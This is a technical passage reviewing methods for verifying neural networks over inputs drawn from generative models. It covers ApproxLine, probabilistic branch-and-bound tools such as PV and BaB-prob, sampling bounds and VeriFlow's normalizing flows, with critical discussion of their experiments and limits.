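This argument applies to relaxing the whole line at once. A verifier could instead divide the latent line into short pieces and relax each one separately, so every average would be of two similar images. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev compared ApproxLine only with relaxations of the whole line, so their experiments don't rule out convex methods that split the input.

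### Experiments on faces

The main experiments used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes such as "bald", "young" and "no beard". The decoder had 74,128 neurons and produced 64-by-64-pixel images. A second network, with 24,676 neurons, detected the attributes. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev chose 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing the same person with the same labels. For each attribute, they bounded the fraction of the line between the two encodings where the detector gave the same output as at the start. This measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a detector that was wrong along the entire line would score 1.

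ApproxLine produced bounds less than 0.002 apart on average and took under 30 seconds. Exact analysis often ran out of memory on a 12-gigabyte graphics card. Sampling often reached the 60-second time limit before its 99.99% confidence interval was narrower than 0.002. HZono, a convex method, was the fastest but did not prove anything.

The comparison understates how well sampling works, because it counted every timeout as an interval from 0 to 1, regardless of the samples already drawn. At 99.99% confidence, an interval of width 0.002 can require about 3.8 million samples, while one of width 0.02 needs only a hundredth as many. Sampling can therefore provide a rough estimate, but ApproxLine is more useful when the user needs certainty or several decimal places.

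A further test on handwritten digits used smaller networks. The layer sizes in the appendix add up to 14,512 neurons in the decoder and 4,804 in the detector, though the main text gives larger totals. Two more precise convex methods, Zonotope and DeepZono, could run on these networks but still proved nothing. Exact analysis now fitted in memory and gave perfect answers, but it took more than twice as long as ApproxLine.

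To study head rotation, Mirman, Gehr and Vechev took one photograph and its mirror image and analysed the line between their encodings in four autoencoders. Even for the worst autoencoder, ApproxLine proved that 32 of the 40 attributes remained correct along the whole line. The other attributes did change somewhere on the line, so loose bounds did not cause the failures. The lower and upper bounds on the share of the line where an attribute was correct differed by at most 0.000003, and each took less than 50 seconds to compute. The test used only one photograph, so the ranking of the four autoencoders could easily be different for another face.

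Another experiment added a mustache to one photograph by moving its latent vector in a direction computed from 80,000 training images. ApproxLine proved that 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", were unaffected. The "no beard" output was correct on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the line. The bounds can't be used to tell which network caused the errors on the rest, because the detector may have mistaken a mustache for a beard, or the decoder may have drawn some beard along with the mustache. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev suggest using a trusted generator to check a detector, or a trusted detector to check a generator. If neither is trusted, the result measures only whether the two agree.

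### What the share of a line leaves out

The line may not represent the edit the user intends. Yuan, Wang and Su (2023), in *Precise and Generalized Robustness Certification for Neural Networks*, point out that interpolating between two orientations of a face may also change the person's apparent gender. The line may also leave the intended range, so that a line from an upright image to one rotated by 30 degrees passes through an image rotated by 90 degrees. The method also needs a suitable image for each end of the line, and a user with a photograph of a standing dog may not have one of the same dog lying down. Yuan and colleagues retrain the generator so that single directions in latent space correspond to single kinds of change.

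Even when the line represents the right edit, the share of it that violates a property is not a model violation probability. A line has no volume in a latent space of 32 or 64 dimensions, so a Gaussian latent distribution gives it probability zero. Q(U) could therefore be zero even if the whole line violated the property, or close to 1 even if the whole line satisfied it. The figure of 0.835 for "no beard" describes one edit of one photograph, not an error rate over faces.

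The uniform weighting also affects the result, even when the latent space has only one dimension and a line can cover nearly all of it. In the earlier example with a single latent number, the property fails whenever z > 1.5. If z is chosen uniformly from −3 to 3, the violating share is exactly 0.25, whereas Q(U) under the Gaussian is 0.067. ApproxLine can in principle use a different distribution along each segment, but the experiments used only uniform ones.

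When the latent space has many dimensions, points on an interpolation can also be unusual draws from the latent distribution. The midpoint between two independent Gaussian vectors tends to be shorter than either of them by a factor of about 1.4. With 64 latent dimensions, only about 3 in 10,000 random draws would be that short. The effect is weaker for two photographs of the same person, because their encodings should be similar.

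Analysing more lines only partly solves the problem. The average over 100 pairs of photographs has guaranteed bounds for those pairs, but applying it to other pairs introduces sampling error. To compute a sound bound on Q(U), the verifier must analyse latent regions that have volume, which it cannot do by tracking only a pair of endpoints.

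## Bounding the probability over a whole latent region

To bound Q(U) instead of the share of a line, a verifier can divide the latent region into boxes and compute a guaranteed output range for each. If the range shows that the property holds everywhere in a box or fails everywhere in it, the verifier has accounted for all of that box's probability and can focus on the others. This is branch and bound, except that the verifier adds up probabilities instead of looking for one counterexample.

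### The algorithm

The verifier starts with a single undecided box, the whole latent region, and repeats these steps:

1. Take the undecided box with the highest probability.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on the output of the composed network over that box.
3. If the bounds prove that the property holds throughout the box, label it safe. If they prove that it fails throughout, label it violating.
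4. Otherwise, cut the box in two along one coordinate and put both halves back among the undecided boxes.

The verifier can stop at any point and report

l = (total probability of the violating boxes)

u = 1 − (total probability of the safe boxes).

These bounds are sound, so l ≤ Q(U) ≤ u. The gap between l and u is the probability of the undecided boxes plus the probability outside the latent region. Taking the most probable undecided box first makes sense because deciding it would narrow the gap most.

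The probability of a box is easy to compute when the latent numbers are independent. For a standard Gaussian and a box B in which each latent number zᵢ runs from aᵢ to bᵢ,

Pr[z ∈ B] = (Φ(b₁) − Φ(a₁)) × (Φ(b₂) − Φ(a₂)) × … × (Φ(b_d) − Φ(a_d)).

For example, the box with z₁ between 0 and 1 and z₂ between 1 and 2 has probability 0.341 × 0.136, or about 0.046. If the latent numbers are correlated Gaussians, Boetius and colleagues start from independent Gaussians and add a linear map in front of the network to create the correlation. The verifier treats this map as one more layer.

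Most of these tools compute the output bounds with CROWN, which encloses a network's output between two linear functions of its input. Unlike interval arithmetic, linear bounds preserve how quantities depend on each other. In the small example, f adds z and |z|. On the box from −4 to 0, interval arithmetic bounds z between −4 and 0 and |z| between 0 and 4, so it puts the sum between −4 and 4 and can't rule out a violation of the limit of 3. On the same box |z| equals −z, so with linear bounds the two terms cancel and the result is exactly 0.

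### The small example, worked through

For example, suppose the latent region runs from −4 to 4, the composed network computes 2·ReLU(z), and the property fails when the output exceeds 3. The method cuts each undecided box at its midpoint.

| Cut at | New boxes, with output range and label | l | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | −4 to 4: 0 to 8, undecided | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | −4 to 0: 0, safe; 0 to 4: 0 to 8, undecided | 0 | 0.5000 |
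| 2 | 0 to 2: 0 to 4, undecided; 2 to 4: 4 to 8, violating | 0.0227 | 0.5000 |
| 1 | 0 to 1: 0 to 2, safe; 1 to 2: 2 to 4, undecided | 0.0227 | 0.1587 |
| 1.5 | 1 to 1.5: 2 to 3, safe; 1.5 to 2: 3 to 4, violating | 0.06678 | 0.06684 |

The last violating box touches the limit at z = 1.5, but a single point has probability zero. No undecided box remains, so the final gap of 0.00006 between the lower and upper bounds is the probability outside the interval from −4 to 4. The true value, 0.06681, lies between the two bounds.

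In this example, repeated halving happens to land exactly on 1.5, where violations begin. If they began at 1.6, some box would always straddle that point. The gap would still shrink quickly, because each cut roughly halves the probability of the straddling box. Ten cuts of the interval from 1 to 2 would leave a probability of about 0.0001 undecided.

### Splitting boxes: PV

Boetius and colleagues released the first version of their algorithm, PV, in 2024. PV can start with an infinite box, so the user doesn't have to choose a bounded latent region in advance. It cuts the box at 0 and then at points whose distance from 0 doubles each time, until the infinite boxes have too little probability to be worth splitting.

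Boetius and colleagues proved that the bounds are valid after every step and that they converge to the true probability if the output has zero probability of falling exactly on the threshold. The convergence proof does not cover the fastest rule they found for choosing which coordinate to cut, which estimates how much each possible cut would help. It does cover a variant that cuts the longest side every so often, which ran about as fast. Both proofs assume exact arithmetic, so they do not guarantee the bounds when the computer rounds.

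PV can also bound expressions that combine several probabilities, such as ratios. This is useful for properties with a precondition on the generated input. In the version of the small example that applies only when the second number is at most 2, the violation probability among inputs that meet this precondition is Pr[1.5 < z ≤ 2] divided by Pr[|z| ≤ 2], or about 0.046. A verifier can bound the numerator and denominator separately and combine the results.

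PV quickly finds rough bounds for the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and 300 hidden neurons, but it tightens them slowly. For one network, PV placed the violation rate between 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, between 0.61% and 2.26% after a minute, and between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. The exact rate is 1.43%, which a specialised counting tool took almost nine hours to compute on faster hardware. Other properties were harder. For one of them, PV had narrowed the violation rate only to between 0% and 30% after an hour.

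### Splitting along the boundary: probabilistic hulls

Cutting a box in half doesn't take into account where the violations are. Li and colleagues instead sample points in the box, keep mainly those whose outputs lie near the safety threshold, and fit a regression tree to them. The tree divides the box into smaller boxes by a series of cuts, chosen so that the sampled outputs within each smaller box are similar. CROWN then checks these smaller boxes, which Li and colleagues call probabilistic hulls. The samples only influence where the cuts fall, so the bounds remain valid even with an unlucky sample, though verification can take longer.

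Li and colleagues tested nine ACAS Xu networks with Gaussian inputs. Their method took 47 to 386 seconds per network and left 0.015 to 0.076 of the probability undecided. It stopped splitting boxes whose probability was below 0.00001, so the largest undecided portion must consist of more than 7,000 boxes. On a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and 100 hidden neurons, where the cut-off was 0.001, the method finished in 13 to 34 seconds but left 0.08 to 0.65 of the probability undecided.

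Li and colleagues report that ordinary branch and bound timed out after two hours on all nine ACAS Xu networks. This comparison probably understates PV's performance. The baseline always cut the longest side, which is not PV's best rule, and the table gives no bounds for the runs that timed out, although branch and bound has valid bounds whenever it stops. Li and colleagues also chose their method's settings by trying 250 combinations on one of the nine networks. A separate test on networks with tanh activations, with a limit of half an hour for both methods, is fairer because it reports both methods' bounds. Their method had the narrower gap between bounds on all nine networks, though on two of them the difference was under 0.003.

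### Splitting neurons: BaB-prob

The leading conventional verifiers often split on the sign of the number entering a ReLU unit instead of cutting the range of an input. Boetius and colleagues considered this promising but difficult, because the resulting regions are no longer boxes and their probabilities take a lot of computation.

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) takes this approach. Each branch of its algorithm assumes the signs of particular neurons. Linear bounds turn these assumptions into linear inequalities on the input, and the probability that a random input satisfies them all bounds the probability of the branch. A ReLU network has finitely many neurons, so the algorithm eventually finishes with an exact answer, whereas box splitting may only converge towards one.

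That guarantee assumes exact branch probabilities. In the experiments, Wang and Tsiotras estimated each one from 100,000 random samples, so the results hold with high confidence but not with certainty. Their calculated confidence is above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems solved. The calculation treats the estimated probabilities as exact. It also doesn't correct for repeated checking, even though the program keeps running until the confidence is high enough.

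Each test problem added small Gaussian noise to a single input. The program had two minutes to decide whether the network would still give the right answer with probability at least 0.95. On handwritten digits, with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, BaB-prob decided every case and PV decided 23%. On ACAS Xu, PV decided 92% and BaB-prob decided 48%. Splitting neurons therefore seems better for inputs with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, while splitting boxes is often better for inputs with only a few.

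| Method | Problem | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV | ACAS Xu, uniform inputs, three networks | 5 | 300 | 1 hour | gap of 0.002 to 0.006 |
| PV | income prediction from census data | 7 variables | 10 | 22 minutes | fairness verdict |
| Probabilistic hulls | ACAS Xu, Gaussian inputs | 5 | 300 | 47 to 386 seconds | gap of 0.015 to 0.076 |
| Probabilistic hulls | rocket landing | 9 | 100 | 13 to 34 seconds | gap of 0.08 to 0.65 |
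| BaB-prob | small colour photographs, fully connected networks | 3,072 | 512 to 10,240 | 0.01 to 7 seconds on average | verdict at a threshold of 0.95 |

BaB-prob is fast on photographs, but it might not be able to handle a whole latent space of similar size. Most neurons stay on the same side of zero under tiny disturbances of one photograph, but not across a latent region that covers everything a generator can produce.

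### Input distributions learned from data

None of these three papers puts a neural generator in front of the network under test. Li and colleagues and Wang and Tsiotras specify Gaussian inputs by hand. Boetius and colleagues come closest, using a Bayesian network fitted to 102,621 records from the US census. A Bayesian network is a set of linked probability tables in which, for instance, the distribution of education depends on sex and race. PV can compute the probability of a box under such a model directly, so it needs no latent vector.

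The task was to check whether a network predicts a high income for women nearly as often as for men. PV's running time roughly doubled with each added variable, from 219 seconds with four variables to 1,314 seconds with seven. With eight, PV did not finish within an hour.

Another of their experiments shows that a fairness verdict can depend on the input distribution. An older fairness benchmark used distributions that gave some probability to impossible people, such as those with a negative age. PV correctly proved all the networks in the benchmark fair under these distributions. When Boetius and colleagues restricted the inputs to realistic ranges, three of the 18 verdicts changed from fair to unfair and a fourth check ran out of time.

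In principle, any of the three methods could verify a composed network with a Gaussian latent vector. The obstacle is cost.

### Why the cost grows

Each cut divides only one latent coordinate. Cutting all d coordinates once produces 2^d boxes, which is 32 for five coordinates and about 10^30 for a hundred. Each box still covers half the range of every coordinate, which is far too coarse for useful bounds. Choosing the cuts well helps when only a few coordinates affect the property, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes in their method still grows exponentially with d in the worst case.

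Boxes also fit diagonal boundaries poorly. Suppose a composed network had no ReLU units and computed (z₁ + … + z₁₀₀)/10, and an output above 1.5 counted as a violation. The output is a standard Gaussian variable, so the violation probability is 0.0668, the same as in the small example. We can look this value up in a table, but computing it by branch and bound with boxes would be infeasible. The output still varies by 1 within a box with sides of length 0.1, and about 10^190 such boxes fit into the cube from −4 to 4 in each dimension.

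The generator's neurons make the problem harder. When a ReLU unit can change sign within a box, linear bounds must enclose its bent graph between two straight lines. In the small example, the upper bound over the whole interval from −4 to 4 is the line z + 4. At z = 0, this bound allows an output of 4, which breaks the limit, although the true output is 0. This error comes from a single unit. In a composed network, errors from the generator's early layers can grow as they pass through its later layers and then through f. The verifier must then split the boxes until most units in both networks keep the same sign within each box.

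Boetius and colleagues found that enlarging a network from 10 to 10,000 neurons hardly changed PV's running time on a census problem with four variables. They warn against generalising from this, since the larger networks did not predict income any better and may have had equally simple boundaries. An image decoder needs its neurons to generate different images, so its boundaries are unlikely to stay simple.

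### A high probability for every condition

Some generators take a conditioning input x as well as a random latent vector z. For example, an image generator might take a chosen distance to a vehicle as x and use z to draw the weather at random. For such models, Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of deep probabilistic models*, proposed requiring that, for every x in a given set, the probability that a random z causes a violation is at most ε. They argue that requiring the property to hold for every z as well would be pointless, because extreme values of a Gaussian z can make any such model produce garbage.

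Their method uses one box and no splitting. Let a violation occur when the network's output h(x, z) is at least 0. The verifier computes a linear function g + ν·z that is at least as large as h(x, z) for every x in the set and every z in the box. Because z is a standard Gaussian, ν·z is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation ‖ν‖, the length of the vector ν. The violation probability is therefore at most

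Φ(g/‖ν‖) + Pr[z outside the box].

The first term is the probability that the linear function reaches 0. The verifier can adjust both the box and the linear function by gradient descent to make the total as small as possible, and every setting it tries gives a valid bound.

This approach solves the hundred-dimensional example above directly, with g = −1.5 and ‖ν‖ = 1. It also works well on the small example if the box runs from −4 to just below 1.5. The output stays under 3 there, so the linear function can be a constant, which makes the first term zero and the second about 0.0668. A poorly chosen box makes the bound much looser. With the box from −4 to 4 and the line z + 4, the bound is 0.84. The method gives no lower bound, so a high result can come from either frequent violations or a loose calculation.

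The argument proves a stronger guarantee than Dvijotham and colleagues require. The same linear function covers every x in the set, so with probability at least 1 − ε, a single draw of z causes no violation for any x in the set. In the vehicle example, a single draw of the weather would have at least that probability of being safe at all the distances considered.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested the method on a neural process, a model that predicts an unknown function from a few of its points. They trained it on cumulative distribution functions, which never decrease. The model's decoder had three hidden layers of 64 units. For each short interval of inputs, the verifier computed limits that held for the prediction with probability at least 0.99, and these limits generally rose from left to right, as expected. The decoder was both a learned generative model and the network being verified.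 The researchers left GANs and conditional VAEs to future work.

### Sampling from the generator

The obvious alternative is to draw latent vectors at random, run the composed network on each and count the violations. If the violation probability is p, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent samples is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the largest violation probability that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

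p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If 300 samples produce no violations, the upper bound is therefore 1%. A bound of one in a million takes about three million samples, or five minutes at 10,000 samples per second. Raising the confidence to 99.99% replaces the 3 with 9.2, which only about triples the number of samples needed.

The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the latent dimension or on how complicated the two networks are. Sampling also works with any architecture and covers the whole latent distribution, not only the part inside a box.

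These advantages make some of the results above look less impressive. For the ACAS Xu network with a violation rate of 1.43%, 10,000 samples would give a 95% interval about 0.5 percentage points wide, while PV's interval was still 0.6 points wide after an hour. The comparison is even less favourable to BaB-prob. If a network makes no errors on 180 random disturbances, we can be 99.99% confident that its probability of keeping the right answer is at least 0.95. The experiments with BaB-prob produced the same kind of statistical conclusion.

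Sampling gives an estimate rather than a rigorous guarantee, which is why Dvijotham and colleagues reject it. But when the generator is only an approximation, the error in that approximation is usually a bigger weakness in the argument than a one in 10,000 chance that the estimate is wrong.

A sound bound is still worth computing when there are very few latent dimensions, because it can take less computation than sampling and be more precise. In the small example, sampling would need about 240 million samples to match the final gap that branch and bound reached with four cuts. As with ApproxLine, the advantage is greatest when the user wants the probability to several decimal places.

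A proof can also bound the probability of very rare violations. If a verifier proves that no violation exists in the cube where each of five latent variables lies between −6 and 6, then Q(U) is at most one in a hundred million. Sampling would need 300 million draws without a violation to support the same bound at 95% confidence. The proof may be difficult, but how difficult depends on how close the network comes to a violation, not on how small the probability outside the cube is.

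Sampling is also weaker when a guarantee must hold for every value of a conditioning input, such as the distance to a vehicle. It can estimate the violation probability at a thousand chosen distances, but without further assumptions it can't rule out a failure at a distance between them. A bound like that of Dvijotham and colleagues covers the whole range.

Finally, a sound bound remains valid no matter how the engineer produced the network. An engineer who keeps retraining f until it passes a fixed set of samples can no longer apply the 3/n rule to that set, and has to draw new samples for the final check. This is only a small inconvenience, since the generator can supply as many as needed. For an image generator with dozens of latent numbers, sampling is the practical choice, because none of the box-splitting experiments involved a comparable problem.

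## Normalizing flows and regions of high density

The cubes and boxes of the earlier sections are easy for a verifier to handle, but their shapes don't correspond to anything meaningful about the generated inputs. A user may prefer to verify, for example, the most probable half of all generated digits. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid and colleagues designed a normalizing flow that lets a verifier search such a region. The paper first appeared in 2024, and AAAI published a revised version in 2026.

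### Upper density level sets

The density formula from the first section, the change-of-variables formula, computes q(x) by multiplying the latent density p(G⁻¹(x)) by a determinant that corrects for stretching. The upper density level set with threshold t contains every x for which q(x) exceeds t. Lowering t enlarges the set, so the user can choose t to make the set's probability 1%, 50% or 99%. No other region with the same probability has a smaller volume. For a single standard Gaussian variable, the level set with probability 50% is the interval from −0.67 to 0.67.

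The latent vectors with the highest density don't always map to the inputs with the highest density, because a flow lowers the density wherever it stretches the space. Suppose a flow with one Gaussian latent number leaves negative values alone and multiplies positive ones by 10. The latent density is 0.397 at z = 0.1 and 0.054 at z = −2. The flow maps z = 0.1 to x = 1 and divides the density there by 10, to 0.040, which is lower than the 0.054 at x = −2.

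G preserves the order of densities if it scales volume by the same factor everywhere. The determinant is then a constant C, so q(x) = C · p(G⁻¹(x)), and q(x) exceeds t exactly when the latent density exceeds t/C. Abu Zaid and colleagues call such a flow uniformly scaling.

### Additive coupling layers

VeriFlow gets its constant determinant from additive coupling layers, which come from an older flow called NICE. Each layer splits its input into two parts, a and b. It passes a through unchanged and adds to b an amount that depends on a:

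a′ = a

b′ = b + m(a).

The function m, known as the conditioner, can be any network, because inverting the layer doesn't require inverting m. Subtracting m(a′) from b′ recovers b. The output a′ doesn't depend on b, so the matrix of partial derivatives is triangular. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its determinant is 1 whatever m computes, and the layer shears space without changing any volume. If m is a ReLU network, the layer is piecewise linear, and so is any stack of such layers.

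A coupling layer leaves half its input unchanged, so the flow also has to mix the numbers between layers. VeriFlow does this with invertible linear maps, each written as the product of a lower and an upper triangular matrix. These maps also have constant determinants. In the 2026 version, every coupling layer sits between a linear map and that map's inverse, so the two determinants cancel. One final linear map sets the overall scale.

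The V-shaped generator from the first section, G(z) = (z, |z|), isn't a flow, because it turns one number into two. A flow needs a second latent number:

G(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, |z₁| + 0.1·z₂).

This map rescales z₂ and then applies an additive coupling layer whose conditioner is |z₁|. The map's Jacobian determinant is 0.1 on both arms of the V. The generated points now form a thin band around the V instead of lying exactly on it.

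### A ball with flat sides

With a constant determinant, the densest region of probability m in the input space is the image of the densest region of probability m in the latent space. For a Gaussian, that latent region is a round ball, which linear constraints can't describe exactly. VeriFlow therefore allows other latent distributions, and the simplest suitable one is the Laplace distribution. For d independent Laplace numbers,

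p(z) = 2^(−d) · e^(−(|z₁| + … + |z_d|)).

This density depends only on the sum of the absolute values, called the L1 norm, and it falls as the norm grows. The densest region is therefore an L1 ball, the set of all z whose L1 norm is at most a radius r. The radius is the value that the norm stays below with probability m. In two dimensions the ball is a diamond, and in three it is an octahedron.

The ball has flat sides, so a verifier can describe it with linear constraints. For each latent number zᵢ, the verifier adds a variable uᵢ with uᵢ ≥ zᵢ and uᵢ ≥ −zᵢ, and it requires u₁ + … + u_d ≤ r. For 100 latent numbers, this takes 201 inequalities. The logarithm of the density is also piecewise linear, so a property can include it directly.

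In the two-number example, a diamond of radius r has probability 1 − (1 + r)e^(−r). The network f adds its two inputs, so its output is 2·ReLU(z₁) + 0.1·z₂. On the diamond, this output is largest at the corner (r, 0), where it equals 2r. The output must not exceed 3, so a verifier can complete a proof up to r = 1.5. That diamond holds 44% of the distribution, which gives Q(U) ≤ 0.56. The true value is about 0.11, and the bound is loose because the diamond is chosen without regard to where the violations lie.

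As with the cubes, the bound depends only on the latent probability outside the region, so it would hold without a constant determinant. The constant determinant adds only the guarantee that the verified inputs are the densest ones.

The Laplace distribution doesn't seem to make the flow less accurate. On full-size images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, Abu Zaid and colleagues measured an average negative log-likelihood of −1,880 with a Laplace distribution and −1,679 with a Gaussian (lower is better).

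### Experiments on handwritten digits

For the 2024 verification experiments, Abu Zaid and colleagues shrank the digits to 10 by 10 pixels and trained a separate flow for each digit, with three coupling layers of 100 neurons. They joined these flows to classifiers that had one to 15 layers and about 90% accuracy. They then used Marabou 2, a solver that can return counterexamples, to search for images that a classifier labelled 7 or 8 with low confidence.

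When the solver searched only the densest 1% of the flow's distribution, it found counterexamples that looked like a 7 and an 8, whereas those it found without a flow looked like noise. Searching a dense region doesn't ensure ordinary-looking images, though, because changing the required confidence could make the counterexamples look less typical even within the same region.

A second set of experiments compared the running times of Marabou and ERAN on a property that holds, namely that every image in part of the densest region of the flow for 0 receives the label 0. ERAN encloses the possible outputs in zonotopes and cannot return counterexamples. For both tools, the running time grew roughly in proportion to the classifier's depth. Both finished within seconds, but Marabou took up to 70 times as long. With a one-layer classifier and larger regions, the difference became much greater. ERAN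 was about 50 times faster on the smallest region, and on another it verified the property in 20 milliseconds while Marabou reached its limit of 200 seconds.

These proofs covered only a subset of the 1% region, because ERAN needs a zonotope as its starting set. An L1 ball in three or more dimensions is not a zonotope, since it has triangular faces and every face of a zonotope is symmetric about its centre. The subset can be extremely small. For 100 Laplace numbers, the largest cube inside the 1% ball runs from −0.78 to 0.78 in each direction and has a probability of about 0.54^100, or 10^−27. Other zonotopes inside the ball may have a higher probability. A latent distribution based on the largest absolute value instead of the sum of absolute values would turn the ball into a cube, but such flows seemed to fit the data less well in early trials.

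The 2026 version of *VeriFlow* uses digits at their full size of 28 by 28 pixels. Abu Zaid and colleagues asked whether a classifier keeps its answer when any image from the flow's dense region changes by up to 0.001 per pixel. A single proof of this kind could replace many proofs about individual images. Marabou took 3.7 seconds, about as long as 170 proofs for individual images. The researchers suggest that the flow could therefore save time on the roughly 1,000 test images of each digit.

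The team hasn't achieved that saving yet. Marabou behaved erratically when the problem combined several networks, so they confined the search to a box containing less than 1% of the intended region. The individual images in the comparison came from the same box, not from the test set. We can infer little about the test images from a proof over so small a box, and a proof over the whole region could take far longer.

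### Dense is not the same as typical

A complete proof over the densest 1% of the model's probability would leave the other 99% unexamined, so it would show only that Q(U) ≤ 0.99. Abu Zaid and colleagues describe an image from this region as among the "top 1%" most typical, which is misleading because in high dimensions the densest inputs are not typical.

If a latent vector has 100 independent Laplace components, each with an average absolute value of 1, its L1 norm averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10. About 95% of latent vectors have a norm between 81 and 121. The 1% ball has a radius of 78, so it contains only unusually short vectors. The density at the centre is e^100 times the density at a norm of 100, but there is so little volume near the centre that random draws almost never land there.

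| Share of the distribution in the ball | Radius of the L1 ball, 100 dimensions | Limit on Q(U) after a complete proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78 | 0.99 |
| 50% | 100 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 125 | 0.01 |
| 99.99% | 142 | 0.0001 |

Covering 99% of the distribution instead of 1% requires a radius only 1.6 times as large. In 100 dimensions, though, this multiplies the volume by about 10^20, and Marabou had already timed out on the 1% ball.

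Abu Zaid and colleagues found that verifiers also tend to return counterexamples from the corners of a region. The corners of an L1 ball are as unrepresentative as those of a cube. At a corner of the 1% ball, one latent number is 78 and the other 99 are zero, whereas the largest of the 100 numbers in a typical Laplace vector is about 5. The resulting image can look nothing like a digit, even though its density is in the top 1%.

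The 2024 version reduces this problem by using a latent distribution whose L1 norm is log-normal, with a median of 2.7 in any number of dimensions. The 1% ball then has a radius of 0.85, and the largest of 100 latent numbers is typically about 0.14. A corner of the ball is still six times as far out as that, compared with 15 times for the Laplace distribution.

The ranking by density also depends on how a file stores the pixels. Suppose a brightness b is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so that every value has the same density. If the file stores b² instead, the density is highest near zero, although the pictures are the same. A change of encoding can therefore change which images count as the densest 1%, but it doesn't change Q(U), which depends only on how often the violating images occur.

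### Which images receive high density

The same difficulty affects researchers who use flows to detect unfamiliar inputs, since they would expect a flow trained on one kind of image to assign lower densities to every other kind. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) describes a well-known failure in which flows trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, usually assign higher densities to photographs of house numbers. If one picks a random image from each collection, the CIFAR-10 image has the higher density less than 10% of the time.

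A poorly trained flow is not the only possible cause. Let O be the distribution of the unfamiliar images and H the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. In the notation used here, the difference in average log density between real and unfamiliar images is

E_P[log q] − E_O[log q] = KL(O‖Q) − KL(P‖Q) + H(O) − H(P).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero when they are identical, so KL(P‖Q) is zero if the flow is perfect. The total can still be negative if the unfamiliar images have much lower entropy than the real ones, as happens when they are plainer and vary less.

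Kim and Yoon tested this explanation by adding faint random noise to the house numbers. Once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01, the flow gave nearly all of them a lower density than the CIFAR-10 images. Kim and Yoon then gave the flow only random noise in place of the images. A separate network made the noise stronger for images less like the training data. The densities separated the two collections about as well as before, so they mainly reflected the amount of noise and not what the pictures showed.

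Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, show a similar pattern. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images with the highest density under these models. They found blank images, blurry images and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Ordinary sampling never produced images of such high density. On a collection of faces, the density estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image, and blurring an image raised its density.

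The densest region of an image flow is therefore likely to contain many plain, smooth images, including some unlike anything in the training data. These extra images don't invalidate a proof, which just covers more than it needs to, but they can produce irrelevant counterexamples. The larger problem is that a small level set leaves out most ordinary, detailed images. This may matter less for tabular data, where densities seldom behave this way, according to *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026).

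### Checking the regions against real digits

Because the flow is invertible, an engineer can run any real image backwards through it, compute the L1 norm of the image's latent vector and check whether that vector lies inside the ball.

Abu Zaid and colleagues applied this check to their full-size digit flows. For the digit 0, the norms of the real images closely matched the intended distribution, and the two cumulative curves differed by at most 0.0375. The directions of the latent vectors did not match. In a symmetric distribution, each latent number should be positive half the time, but only about half of the 784 numbers passed a test for this.

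The researchers conclude that the flow's dense regions contain the true dense regions, plus some unrealistic images. In their conference poster, they call such over-approximations admissible for verification. The evidence supports a slightly weaker conclusion. The matching norms show that a region meant to hold 90% of the digits holds about 90% of them, but not that these are the densest 90% of real digits. A proof needs only the share to be right, and if it is wrong, the engineer can adjust the radius until the ball holds the desired fraction of a held-out set of images.

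### What a constant determinant rules out

A constant determinant also limits which data the flow can fit. If G multiplies every volume by the same factor, the regions containing the densest 90% and the densest 50% of generated inputs have volumes in the same ratio as the corresponding latent balls. Training can change the scale but not this ratio. With two Laplace latent variables, the balls have radii of 3.89 and 1.68, so the 90% region always has 5.4 times the area of the 50% region. If the real data were spread evenly over a square, the ratio would be 1.8, which the flow could not match.

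*On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* (Draxler, Wahl and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this limit. For some data, every flow with a constant determinant and a Gaussian latent distribution stays at least a fixed KL divergence from the true distribution, however large its networks are. The paper also shows that such a flow has as many density peaks as its latent distribution. A Gaussian or Laplace distribution has one peak, so a flow trained on two separate clusters leaves a thin bridge of high density between them. A verifier would treat images on the bridge as high-density inputs, even though they would belong to neither cluster.

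Training one flow per digit reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because people write a 7 both with and without a crossbar. Draxler and colleagues suggest learning the distribution of the latent vector's length, and the 2026 version of *VeriFlow* does this for the L1 norm. This lets the volumes of the dense regions adapt to the data. To model separate peaks, the flow would need a latent distribution with several peaks, whose densest region would no longer be a single ball.

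The limit may be mild for some data. Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, trained flows with constant and with variable determinants on a mixture of two Gaussian clusters, in up to 128 dimensions. The two types estimated the density about equally well, but at 128 dimensions only the constant-determinant flow still ranked points in the right order by latent norm. These results may not carry over to photographs, which are far more complicated.

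### The cost of keeping every dimension

Invertibility is probably the feature of flows that makes verification hardest, because it keeps the latent space as large as the input. Even the flows for full-size digit images have 784 latent dimensions, far too many for the methods that split the latent space into boxes.

Real images also vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, and a flow can't represent this exactly. In the two-number example, we can replace the factor 0.1 with a smaller number s. If all the training data lie exactly on the V, shrinking s raises their density in proportion to 1/s, so the training score can grow without limit. Researchers call this problem exploding determinants. Abu Zaid and colleagues encountered it on many tasks and counteracted it by penalising extreme linear maps. They also trained on slightly noisy copies of the data, which improved the fit.

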